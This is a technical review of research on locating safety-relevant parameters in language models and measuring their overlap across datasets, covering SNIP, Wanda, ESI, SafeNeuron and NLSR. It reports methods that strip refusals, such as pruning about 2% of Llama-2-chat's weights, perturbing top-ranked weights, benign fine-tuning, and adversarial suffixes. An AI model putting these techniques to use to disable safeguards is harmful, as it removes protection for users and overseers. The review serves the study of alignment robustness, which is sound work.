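# Whether safety-relevant parameters in language models overlap across tasks and domains

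## How safety-relevant parameters are found and how their overlap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers it learns in training. After training a model on a very large body of text, developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This further training is called safety alignment. Several research groups have tried to find which weights this safe behaviour depends on. They call a subset of weights, neurons or layers a safety region if altering it changes how safely the model behaves.

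Anyone who adapts an aligned model to a new task by training it further (fine-tuning it) could try to protect its safety by freezing the safety region, which keeps those weights fixed while the rest of the model learns. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of protection as a central motive for looking for safety regions. The plan depends on whether safety regions overlap and whether freezing them is enough to preserve safety. A researcher looking for the weights behind refusals to write malware may not find the same weights as one studying refusals in a second language. If the region also differs between kinds of harm, freezing the one for malware may do little for hate speech. Even freezing the right weights will not help if the others can undo refusals by themselves.

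Some protection seems necessary, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another everyday dataset, raised it somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, so some of the damage comes from the training settings and not from the data alone.

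Newer models still show the effect, though its size varies widely. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, but less than harmful data causes. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. In *Safety Offset Learning*, however, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest degradation from ordinary benign data in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and they note that some datasets regarded as benign contain examples that a content filter flags. Benign fine-tuning can therefore break safety, but how much it does so depends on the data and the model.

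### Weights, neurons, layers and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically structured layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which processes each token separately. Both consist mostly of weight matrices. A matrix $W$ turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. In this report, a neuron means a whole row or column of such a matrix. Usage varies between papers, and Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" for a single weight in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*.

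Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has only 65,536. The product $BA$ can still change all 16.8 million entries, but only in patterns built from eight directions. Overlap in the weights changed therefore needs a different measure from overlap in the directions of change.

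Li and colleagues compare published methods that identify safety regions as single weights, neurons, runs of consecutive layers, or weights inside a LoRA adapter, and find no consensus on which level is right. A 60% overlap between two lists of neurons is not equivalent to a 60% overlap between two lists of weights, because one neuron contains thousands of weights.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) summarises the few techniques that alignment training usually combines. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The resulting refusals are very uniform. In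 that paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. Because of this uniformity, experimenters often search each answer for stock refusal phrases and report the share of harmful requests without one as the attack success rate. This measure is easy to compute but crude, since an answer can lack a refusal phrase and still be useless to an attacker.

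### Two meanings of "safety-relevant"

Researchers use "safety-relevant weights" in two senses. In the importance sense, a weight is safety-relevant if safe behaviour depends on it, so that the model would refuse less reliably without it. In the update sense, a weight is safety-relevant if safety training changed it.

The update sense is the easier one to compute. The update is the weights after training minus the weights before it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) write the alignment update as $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$, the aligned model minus its base model, in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. Turning an update into a list of changed weights requires a threshold for what counts as a change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001 in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. The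 choice of threshold can matter a lot. In one of their models, Eurus-7b after preference training, about 4% of the weights count as changed at this threshold and about 28% at one a thousand times smaller.

The two senses can easily pick out different weights. Wei and colleagues observe that before a model can refuse a request for help with fraud, it must identify the request as one for instructions and fraud as harmful. Refusals depend on the weights used for this, even though those weights may date from the first round of training and alignment may have hardly changed them. Alignment also teaches tone, formatting and helpfulness, and some of the weights it changes for those purposes could be returned to their old values without affecting refusals. When one experiment finds a lot of overlap and another finds little, it is worth checking first whether the phrase had the same meaning in both.

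### Estimating the importance of a weight

The obvious way to test a weight's importance is to set it to zero and record how much the loss changes on the identification dataset, a set of harmful prompts with refusals as the answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the refusal, so a low loss means a likely refusal. One then restores the weight and tests the next. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) points out that this takes one run over the data for every weight, plus one for the intact network, which is already prohibitive for networks with millions of weights.

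Their way round it is to give each weight an imaginary switch, 1 for present and 0 for removed, and to compute how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move away from 1. By the chain rule that rate equals the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, and one forward and one backward pass give it for all weights together. Lee and colleagues designed the score for pruning networks before training. Wei and colleagues applied it to finished chat models and safety data, averaging over the examples $x$ in the identification dataset $D$:

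$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\left|\,W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|$$

If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2, removing it means moving it by −0.5, so the loss should change by about −0.1, and the score is 0.1. The lower loss means that the refusal has become more likely. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 would get the same score, although removing it makes the refusal less likely. SNIP discards the sign by taking the absolute value, because Lee and colleagues wanted to find every influential connection, regardless of the direction of its effect. A high SNIP score therefore marks a weight as influential on refusals without showing whether it supports them.

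The score is also only a first-order estimate. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to a weight, but setting a weight to zero is often not a small change. Because the score considers weights one at a time, two weights that can compensate for each other may each look dispensable, even though removing both would have a serious effect.

Wanda, the other common score, needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from an output with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.1 and $w_2$ is 0.5. If one had to delete one of them, the smaller weight looks like the natural choice. But if $x_1$ is typically 20 and $x_2$ typically 1, the first term contributes 2 to the output and the second only 0.5, so deleting the larger weight does less harm. The score therefore multiplies the size of the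 weight by the size of its usual input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all tokens in the data. Wei and colleagues count only the tokens of the response, since the refusal is what interests them.

In this formula, the data affect only one number per input, and the factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every dataset. Two Wanda lists from unrelated datasets will therefore share many weights simply because those weights are large. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. The weights attached to those inputs will rank high for almost any text, which adds to the overlap. SNIP scores also contain the weight as a factor, but they multiply it by a gradient that can differ for every weight and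 every example. Wanda lists should therefore agree with each other more than SNIP lists do, and the extra agreement may have nothing to do with safety.

With either score, Wei and colleagues rank the weights within each row of each matrix and take the top few percent. A list made this way contains plenty of weights that the model needs for everything it does, and in Llama-2-chat removing the top scorers wrecked ordinary ability along with safety. Their remedy is subtraction. They score the same weights a second time on a utility dataset of harmless instructions and answers, take the top $p$% of that ranking, and delete those weights from the top $q$% of the safety ranking:

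$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

The remaining weights form a utility-isolated region, which scores high for refusals but not for ordinary work. The region leaves out any weight that serves both purposes, even if refusals depend on it heavily. Its contents also depend on the choice of $p$ and $q$, and neither has a natural value.

### Measuring overlap, and how much to expect by chance

The most common measure of agreement between two lists of weights is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. It is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and it runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Li and colleagues extend it to any number of lists by dividing the number of weights on all of them by the number on at least one.

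Mukherjee and colleagues use a one-sided overlap instead, the share of one list that also appears on the other:

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}, \qquad o_2 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_2|}$$

When two overlapping lists of parameters differ in length, the shared parameters make up a different percentage of each. If every parameter on a short list also appears on a list ten times as long, the overlap is 100% of the short list and 10% of the long one.

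These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what two random lists would give. For one-sided overlap, the expected share of list 1 that falls on list 2 is the fraction of the model that list 2 covers. For IoU, two random lists that each cover a fraction $p$ of the model have an expected value of about $p/(2-p)$. In a model with a million weights, two random 3% lists have 30,000 weights each. They share about 900 and together cover about 59,100, so the IoU is about 0.015. Two random 20% lists have 200,000 weights each, share about 40,000, and together cover about 360,000, so the one-sided overlap is about 20% and the IoU is about 0.11.

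An overlap of 20% is well above chance when each list covers 3% of a model's parameters, but no better than chance when each covers 20%. With ten random lists that each cover 20%, the IoU across all ten would be only about one in nine million.

Exceeding chance is a weak test, though, because the random baseline assumes that every weight is equally likely to make the list. That is false for Wanda at least, because large weights and large inputs favour the same entries every time. A stricter comparison is the overlap between a safety list and a utility list made by the same method. If two safety lists overlap with each other no more than either overlaps with the utility list, their overlap probably reflects the method, or general ability, more than safety.

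The same overlap can look strong or weak depending on the measure. For example, ten lists of 100 weights each might all share the same 80 weights, while the other 20 on each list appear on no other list.

- One-sided overlap between any two lists is 80/100, or 0.80.
- IoU between any two lists is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 0.67.
- IoU across all ten is 80/(80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29.

The same ten lists give both 0.80, which on its own suggests that the safety region is largely stable, and 0.29, which on its own suggests that it is mostly an artefact of the dataset. The second figure, the many-way IoU, also depends on the number of lists. It would be 0.57 with three lists and 0.07 with fifty, even though the shared core would stay at 80 weights. A many-way IoU that keeps falling as datasets are added therefore doesn't prove that the lists have no common core. To test that, one has to check whether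 the intersection itself stops shrinking.

Pairwise overlaps don't show how many weights are common to all the lists. If three lists of 100 weights share the same 50, every pairwise overlap is 0.50. The overlaps are also 0.50 if each pair shares a different 50, but then no weight is on all three lists.

Subtracting the utility list changes the figures again. Suppose it removes 60 of the 80 shared weights and 5 of each list's 20 private weights in the ten-list example. Each list then has 20 shared and 15 private weights, and the ten-way IoU drops from 0.29 to 20/170, or 0.12. A drop like this shows that much of the overlap consisted of weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. The subtraction cannot show whether those weights are irrelevant to safety.

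Lists of weights are the wrong object for some questions, because training can change the same weights in quite different patterns. The alternative is to compare subspaces, that is, sets of directions, each of which mixes many weights. Ponkshe and colleagues break each update into ranked directions by singular value decomposition and keep the leading ones until they account for a chosen fraction of the update's total squared size. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions kept from two updates, the overlap is

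$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical or one contains the other. For two lines, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so lines at 45 degrees have an overlap of 0.5.

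The chance level is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by $d$, the number of dimensions available. For 100 directions out of 4,096 it is about 0.02, and for 2,048 directions it is 0.5. High subspace overlap is therefore only informative when the subspaces are small.

Comparing lists of weights and comparing subspaces can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of updates. For example, in a matrix with two rows and two columns, one update might add 1 to both entries of the first column, while a second adds 1 to the upper of those entries and subtracts 1 from the lower. The two updates change the same weights, so their lists match, but their directions are at right angles, so their subspace overlap is 0. A third update might add 1 to both entries of the second column. It shares no weights with the first update, but their subspace overlap is 1. The two kinds of measurement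 can also differ for real updates. Mukherjee and colleagues find that reinforcement learning changes a minority of the weights, but that the changes span nearly all the available directions.

Subspace overlap also cannot be used to distinguish training that strengthens refusals from training that undoes them, because an update and its exact reverse occupy the same subspace.

### Overlap of lists and transfer of function

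Every measure so far compares lists or directions. None tests whether the weights found in one setting have the same function in another, which is usually what people want to know.

Two sets of components can overlap heavily without performing the same function. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) studies circuits, small sets of connected components that are supposed to carry out one task inside a model. For the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, an automatic method produced a circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Run by itself, the automatic circuit reproduced 0% of the model's behaviour on the task. On a second task, comparing numbers, the equivalent figure was 51%. A circuit can fail despite high overlap if the few components it lacks are ones that the rest depend on.

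Recent safety work has begun to separate the two issues. *Safety Kernel* (2026) takes the intersection of the top-ranked safety neurons in several languages, and states that this intersection shows only consistent identification. To show that the shared neurons matter, it then suppresses them and measures the effect on safety. *SEDATE* (2026) tests transfer more directly. It selects neurons using one dataset of harmful requests, intervenes on them, and finds that the model also becomes safer on datasets and in languages not used in the selection.

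Removing the weights found with one dataset can also stop refusals in another domain, even when the two domains' lists barely overlap. Suppose a model's refusals depend on a chain of weights, each passing its result to the next. The early weights might score highest on malware prompts and the late ones on hate-speech prompts. The two lists would have an IoU near zero, but removing either set of weights would stop both kinds of refusal. Cut-offs can also lower the measured overlap, though by less, since a weight just inside the top 3% for one dataset may rank just outside it for another while mattering almost equally to both. To find out whether domains A and B depend on the same mechanism, one has to remove the weights found with A and then count how many harmful requests from B the model answers.

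## Safety and general ability in Llama-2-chat

Much of the later work on safety regions builds on an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who tried to remove refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat while preserving the models' other abilities. They chose these models partly because few other open models at the time had strong safety training. Both are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

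Wei and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. They used 420 of them, paired with Llama-2-7B-chat's own refusals, to score the weights, and kept the other 100 for testing. For the utility scores, they used a cleaned version of Alpaca with anything that looked safety-related removed. They measured utility as average accuracy on six short tests of reading, common sense and school science. Three of the tests offer two answer choices and three offer about four, so guessing would score roughly 37.5%. The intact 7B model scored 58%.

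### Removing weights with and without the shared ones

Wei and colleagues first removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including any that also mattered for general ability. The 7B model lost its safety completely, but its accuracy also fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. This result is little evidence about safety, because a model that can only produce gibberish uses no refusal phrases and so looks fully unsafe. They suspect that the damage to the model's grammar contributed to the loss of safety.

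They then subtracted the top utility weights from the list and removed only the remaining weights from the model. The intact 7B model had complied with none of the plain harmful requests. The adversarial suffixes below are strings that attackers optimise to get a request past a model's refusals.

| Share of weights removed from the 7B model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, adversarial suffix | Accuracy |
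|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 51% |

Removing under 3% of the weights therefore nearly eliminated refusals while accuracy stayed above 50%. But the intact model scored about 20 points above guessing and the last model in the table about 13, so it had lost roughly a third of its measurable ability. Removing 0.86% of the weights didn't reduce accuracy, but that model still refused 94% of plain requests. The removals that preserved accuracy mostly weakened the model's resistance to attacks. This is clearer in the 13B model, because the suffixes never worked on it before the removal. After Wei and colleagues removed 0.53% of its weights, the suffixes worked 84% of the time and plain requests 13% of the time.

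Wei and colleagues also selected these results from many combinations of list lengths, reporting the ones that hurt safety most with the least loss of accuracy.

The subtraction also gives an estimate of the overlap between the two lists. When each list held the top 5% of weights, 2.41% of the model's weights remained after subtraction, so about 52% of the safety list was also on the utility list, compared with 5% expected by chance. With 1% lists, the overlap was about 37%, compared with 1% by chance. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing requests in Llama-2-chat therefore also matter for answering requests.

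Wei and colleagues repeated the scoring using only the opening judgement of each refusal (such as "I am sorry") instead of the whole answer, and found a very similar trade-off between safety and accuracy. The isolated region may therefore have as much to do with starting a refusal as with recognising harm.

### The same experiment with directions

Wei and colleagues also tried removing directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights. They fed the safety data through a layer, collected its outputs, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which those outputs were largest. They call these directions ranks, and the matrices of the 7B model have 4,096 of them. Removing only the top safety rank cut accuracy to 38%, so the model's general ability depended on that direction, as it did on the top safety weights.

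The counterpart of subtraction is orthogonal projection. Let $\Pi^s$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of an output lying along the top safety directions, and $\Pi^u$ the same for the top utility directions. The part they removed from the weight matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

Read from right to left, the formula takes the layer's output, keeps its safety part, and removes from that part anything along the utility directions. Suppose a layer has two outputs, the utility direction is (1, 0), and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the layer produces (6, 8) on a harmful request, the whole output lies along the safety direction. The edit removes (0, 8) and leaves (6, 0). A list must include or exclude a shared weight entirely, whereas this edit removes only the unshared part of a partly shared direction.

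But the protection is incomplete. An ordinary output of (10, 0) also has a safety part, (3.6, 4.8), so the edit subtracts (0, 4.8) and the layer now produces (10, −4.8). The amount along the utility direction is unchanged, but the output has a new component, which may affect later layers.

The method reduced the 7B model's accuracy only slightly. Removing what was left of the top six safety directions after protecting the top 96 utility directions raised attack success on plain requests to 71% and kept accuracy at 58%. All the edits that Wei and colleagues highlight for this model involve fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks. Safety was harder to separate from general ability in the 13B model. Four of its five best settings gave attack success of only 30% to 41% on plain requests. The fifth reached 91%, but its accuracy fell to 52%, about ten points below the highest among the other four.

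### Overlap layer by layer

Wei and colleagues then computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the top 5% safety weights and the top 5% utility weights for each matrix in the 7B model. The overlap was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and the leading directions of the safety and utility outputs also overlapped less there. Refusals and ordinary answers therefore share a smaller proportion of their most important weights in the MLP layers.

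Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row, so every row of every matrix contributes 5% of its weights to the list, whether or not it matters much for refusals. The comparison can measure how distinct the two lists are within a layer, but not how important the layer is. It therefore doesn't show that safety is mostly located in the MLPs.

Differences in what attention and MLPs can do may explain the pattern. A model needs attention to understand any request, harmful or not. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that MLP neurons cannot directly detect which word of a prompt is harmful, because they cannot compare tokens, and must instead transform and stabilise existing safety signals. If so, attention would do more of the reading that every request requires, and the MLPs more of the specialised work that follows. This explanation fits the overlap figures, but Wei and colleagues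 did not test it.

### Safety and helpfulness use many of the same neurons

Developers want models to be helpful as well as accurate on multiple-choice tests. Helpfulness, meaning how useful people find a model's answers, seems to overlap with safety more than test accuracy does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, studied this overlap in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first taught each base model to chat, then trained it with DPO to prefer harmless answers. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations (the values they output) on the same text changed after DPO training.

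The top 20,000 neurons made up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. To test whether these neurons mattered, Chen and colleagues had the less safe version write an answer and, at every token, replaced these neurons' activations with those from the safer version. This restored over 90% of the safety performance without affecting general ability. The top neurons from five training runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95%.

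The training method limits what this result can show. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which in their set-up learns one multiplier for each MLP neuron and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training could not directly change attention, so the experiment can't show whether safety training would otherwise have used it. Runs that can adjust only these multipliers may also give more similar results than runs that can change every weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how full fine-tuning would affect their result.

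The paper repeats the neuron ranking after training on seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much less with those for reasoning and information extraction. Gemma was an exception on one of the safety datasets, which the paper attributes to the model's small size. About 15,000 neurons were on both the harmlessness list and the helpfulness list. If each list held 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiment, 75% of each list was also on the other, compared with about 6% expected by chance in Llama-2.

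Chen and colleagues then swapped activations on the shared neurons only. They scored the answers with one model that rates harm and another that rates helpfulness. In the paper's June 2024 version, giving the safety-trained Llama-2 the activations of the helpfulness-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. The opposite swap lowered the helpfulness-trained model's harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Scores for Mistral and Gemma moved in the same directions, though the first swap had a much smaller effect in Gemma (2.1 and 2.8 points).

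Developers call the loss of helpfulness from safety training the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues attribute it to safety and helpfulness requiring different activation patterns in the same neurons. On this account, high overlap indicates that the two goals conflict, and choosing different neurons for safety training would be difficult because the useful ones are already in use. But part of the conflict probably comes from the test. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection for testing how models respond to harmful questions, and refusing such a question tends to look unhelpful whichever neurons produce the refusal. The tax on ordinary requests could be much smaller.

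### Where the critical weights lie in newer models

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, bring the search up to date with a score they call Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\,\right|$$

It differs from SNIP in both factors. It replaces the loss on a fixed set of refusals with $S$, the average probability that a separate judge model assigns to "safe" when given the model's own answers to harmful prompts. A safe answer therefore counts even if it looks nothing like a stock refusal. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient, so Qi, Wu and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of all tokens, which the judge can take as input and the gradient can pass through.

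The other factor in ESI is $\sigma(\theta_i)$, the standard deviation of the weight. SNIP uses the weight's size instead, so a weight near zero gets a SNIP score near zero, even though fine-tuning could still move it a long way in either direction. Suppose a weight is 0.001, a typical variation is 0.02, and the gradient is 5 under either objective. The weight's SNIP score is 0.005 and its ESI score is 0.1. A finished model has only one value for each weight, so the standard deviation presumably comes from the spread of the surrounding weights.

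Qi, Wu and colleagues checked the score by adding random noise to the top-ranked weights and counting how often the model then complied fully with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, adding noise to the top 1% of weights by ESI raised attack success in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 15.3% to 59.1%. Attack success was 37.6% with noise on the top 1% by SNIP and 15.6% with noise on a random 1%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, attack success rose from 3.2% to 24.2% with ESI and to 9.8% with SNIP.

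This test improves on the refusal-phrase count because GPT-4o graded the answers and only full compliance counted, so gibberish could not pass as a successful attack. The scores came from AdvBench prompts, but the damage carried over to requests from other collections. However, the perturbation test does not measure utility, and it somewhat favours ESI because it adds noise, whose effect ESI is meant to predict, whereas SNIP predicts the effect of deletion.

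ESI ranks weights across the whole model, so it can show where the critical ones concentrate. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, many critical weights are in the middle layers, in the MLPs and especially in the attention value matrices. Mixture-of-experts models have many parallel MLPs (experts) in a layer and send each token through only a few of them. In these models, the critical weights concentrate in the MLPs of the late layers.

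Qi, Wu and colleagues present these locations as observations, so any explanation is tentative. A natural one for dense models is that the value matrix determines what information attention copies from one token to another. Once a model has detected a harmful request, that information has to reach the point where its answer begins, so disturbing the matrices that carry it could do a lot of damage. This fits an older result from Wei and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within attention) in Llama-2-7B-chat. About half could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and those trained on heads in the middle of the model tended to do best.

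The shift in mixture-of-experts models is harder to explain. The experts hold most of the weights, so they would take up much of a global ranking by number alone. That might explain the move from attention to MLPs, but not the move to late layers.

Other methods locate the safety-critical parts elsewhere. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, find safety neurons mainly in self-attention, where they account for under 1% of all parameters. Chen and colleagues found MLP safety neurons mostly in the deeper layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but some must come from the methods, since they score different things and Chen and colleagues didn't examine attention.

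### Do removable weights make a safety module?

Being able to remove these weights with little loss of utility does not by itself show that the model has a separate safety module. This matters in practice because researchers still use subtraction. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) applies it to models that read images as well as text. It removes neurons with high scores on benign inputs and treats those left as specialised for safety.

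The subtraction selects for separability. Wei and colleagues say they are looking for the weights that contribute only to safety. They exclude every weight that scores high for ordinary tasks before choosing which ones to remove from the model, so it is not very surprising that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

The loss of refusals is the result that could have come out differently. If refusals depended entirely on weights shared with ordinary tasks, removing the remaining safety weights would not have affected them. Wei and colleagues therefore showed that refusals in Llama-2-chat need some weights that ordinary answers can largely do without. This is a much weaker claim than that the model has a self-contained refusal module. Suppose a refusal takes three steps: understanding the request, judging it harmful, and opening the answer with "I cannot". If the first two steps use weights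 that also serve ordinary tasks, subtracting those shared weights leaves only the weights for the third. Removing these would stop every refusal and leave utility unchanged, exactly as removing a self-contained module would.

The Llama-2-chat evidence fits this picture fairly well. Half the attention heads carried information about harm. At the same accuracy, however, removing the heads that best detected harm damaged safety less than removing the subtracted weights. Scoring only the opening judgement worked about as well as scoring the whole refusal. Freezing the top safety weights did little to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals, which would be odd if those weights contained the whole mechanism.

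Which weights count as "safety-only" also depends on what the utility data include. A weight that helps a model correct a false premise or break bad news gently would remain in the safety-only set after the subtraction if Alpaca rarely called for it, and removing it would not lower scores on the six accuracy tests. Wei and colleagues note that their method applies to other behaviours, so a useful control would be to run it on one that nobody thinks of as a module, such as writing in rhyme. If 2% of the weights could be removed in the same way for rhyme, the result would be evidence about large networks in general and not much about safety.

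## Safety regions found with ten different datasets

Wei and colleagues located their safety region using prompts from one dataset, AdvBench. If the region is a real part of the model, other harmful prompts should lead to roughly the same weights. Li and colleagues tested this by running published methods on ten datasets each and comparing the resulting regions.

They adapt their standard from research on knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a model without disturbing others. On their account, a meaningful safety region should meet at least three criteria:

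- Reliability: altering or freezing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: altering the region leaves unrelated abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different identification datasets lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

Earlier work had mostly checked reliability and locality, which a researcher can test by removing a single region and measuring refusals and accuracy. Testing convergent identifiability requires finding the region several times and comparing the results, which the earlier papers had not done. Most had used only one identification dataset. Wei and colleagues had drawn several samples but did not check whether the resulting regions agreed.

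### How the methods choose a region

Li and colleagues tested four methods that work at different levels of detail. For single weights, they used Wei and colleagues' method with both of its scores, SNIP and Wanda.

For neurons they used SafeNeuron, the method of Zhao and colleagues. For each harmful query $x$, it scores a neuron $N$ by how far the model's internal representation $h$ moves when one sets the neuron's weights to zero:

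$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

In their tests, Li and colleagues counted a neuron as active for a query if its score was among the top 1,000 in its attention matrix or the top 2,000 in its feed-forward matrix. The safety region consists of the neurons that are active for every query in the dataset. The score measures how much a neuron contributes to processing a harmful query, regardless of whether the model refuses, so a neuron that helps process queries of every kind can also qualify.

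Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, look for safety-critical weights inside a LoRA adapter. They start from two versions of the adapter, $W_0$ from supervised fine-tuning and a safer $W_a$ from preference training, and exaggerate the difference between them:

$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0)$$

If preference training raised a weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and $\beta$ is 1, the exaggerated weight is 0.4. They then keep only the directions that contribute most to the adapter's outputs on safety data, and select the top 20% of weights by magnitude.

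The remaining method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce it, so it has no overlap figures.

### Ten-way overlap

For SNIP and Wanda, one of the ten datasets came from AdvBench, as in the original experiment. For SafeNeuron, one came from the training data of a defence called circuit breakers, as in the original paper. The other nine datasets for each of these three methods were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers labelled by kind and severity of harm. For NLSR, all ten came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Every dataset mixed several kinds of harm. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR.

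| Method | Items in the region | Ten-way IoU | Ten-way IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Each range covers three or four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For SNIP and Wanda, the ranges also cover several list lengths.

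Li and colleagues treat an IoU of 1 as the ideal and conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism. But the datasets may share more weights than one might infer from these IoUs. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP lists of the top 1% of weights had a ten-way IoU of 0.29. Since all ten lists have the same length, the weights common to all of them make up between 31% of each list (if every other weight appears on nine lists) and 80% (if every other weight appears on only one). For Wanda, which had an IoU of 0.57 at the same list length, the range is 60% to 93%.

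Llama-2-7B has roughly 6.5 billion weights in its layers, so a 1% list contains about 65 million. At least 20 million weights are on all ten SNIP lists. If ten lists of that length were chosen at random, almost certainly no weight would be on all ten.

Together, the ten SNIP lists cover between 1.1% and 2.8% of the weights. A developer who wants to freeze the safety region could therefore freeze every weight that appears on at least one list and still train over 97% of the model, so disagreement between the lists doesn't by itself make freezing impractical. However, this approach might miss weights that matter for harms outside the ten datasets, and freezing may not preserve safety anyway.

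Wanda's lists agree more than SNIP's, as its formula would suggest. Longer lists also agree more. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP's overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1% to 0.42 for the top 9%, and Wanda's from 0.57 to 0.72. Overlap has to rise eventually, because lists of all the weights would be identical. But the increase also fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the safety region may have no precise boundary. If so, strict cut-offs would understate the agreement.

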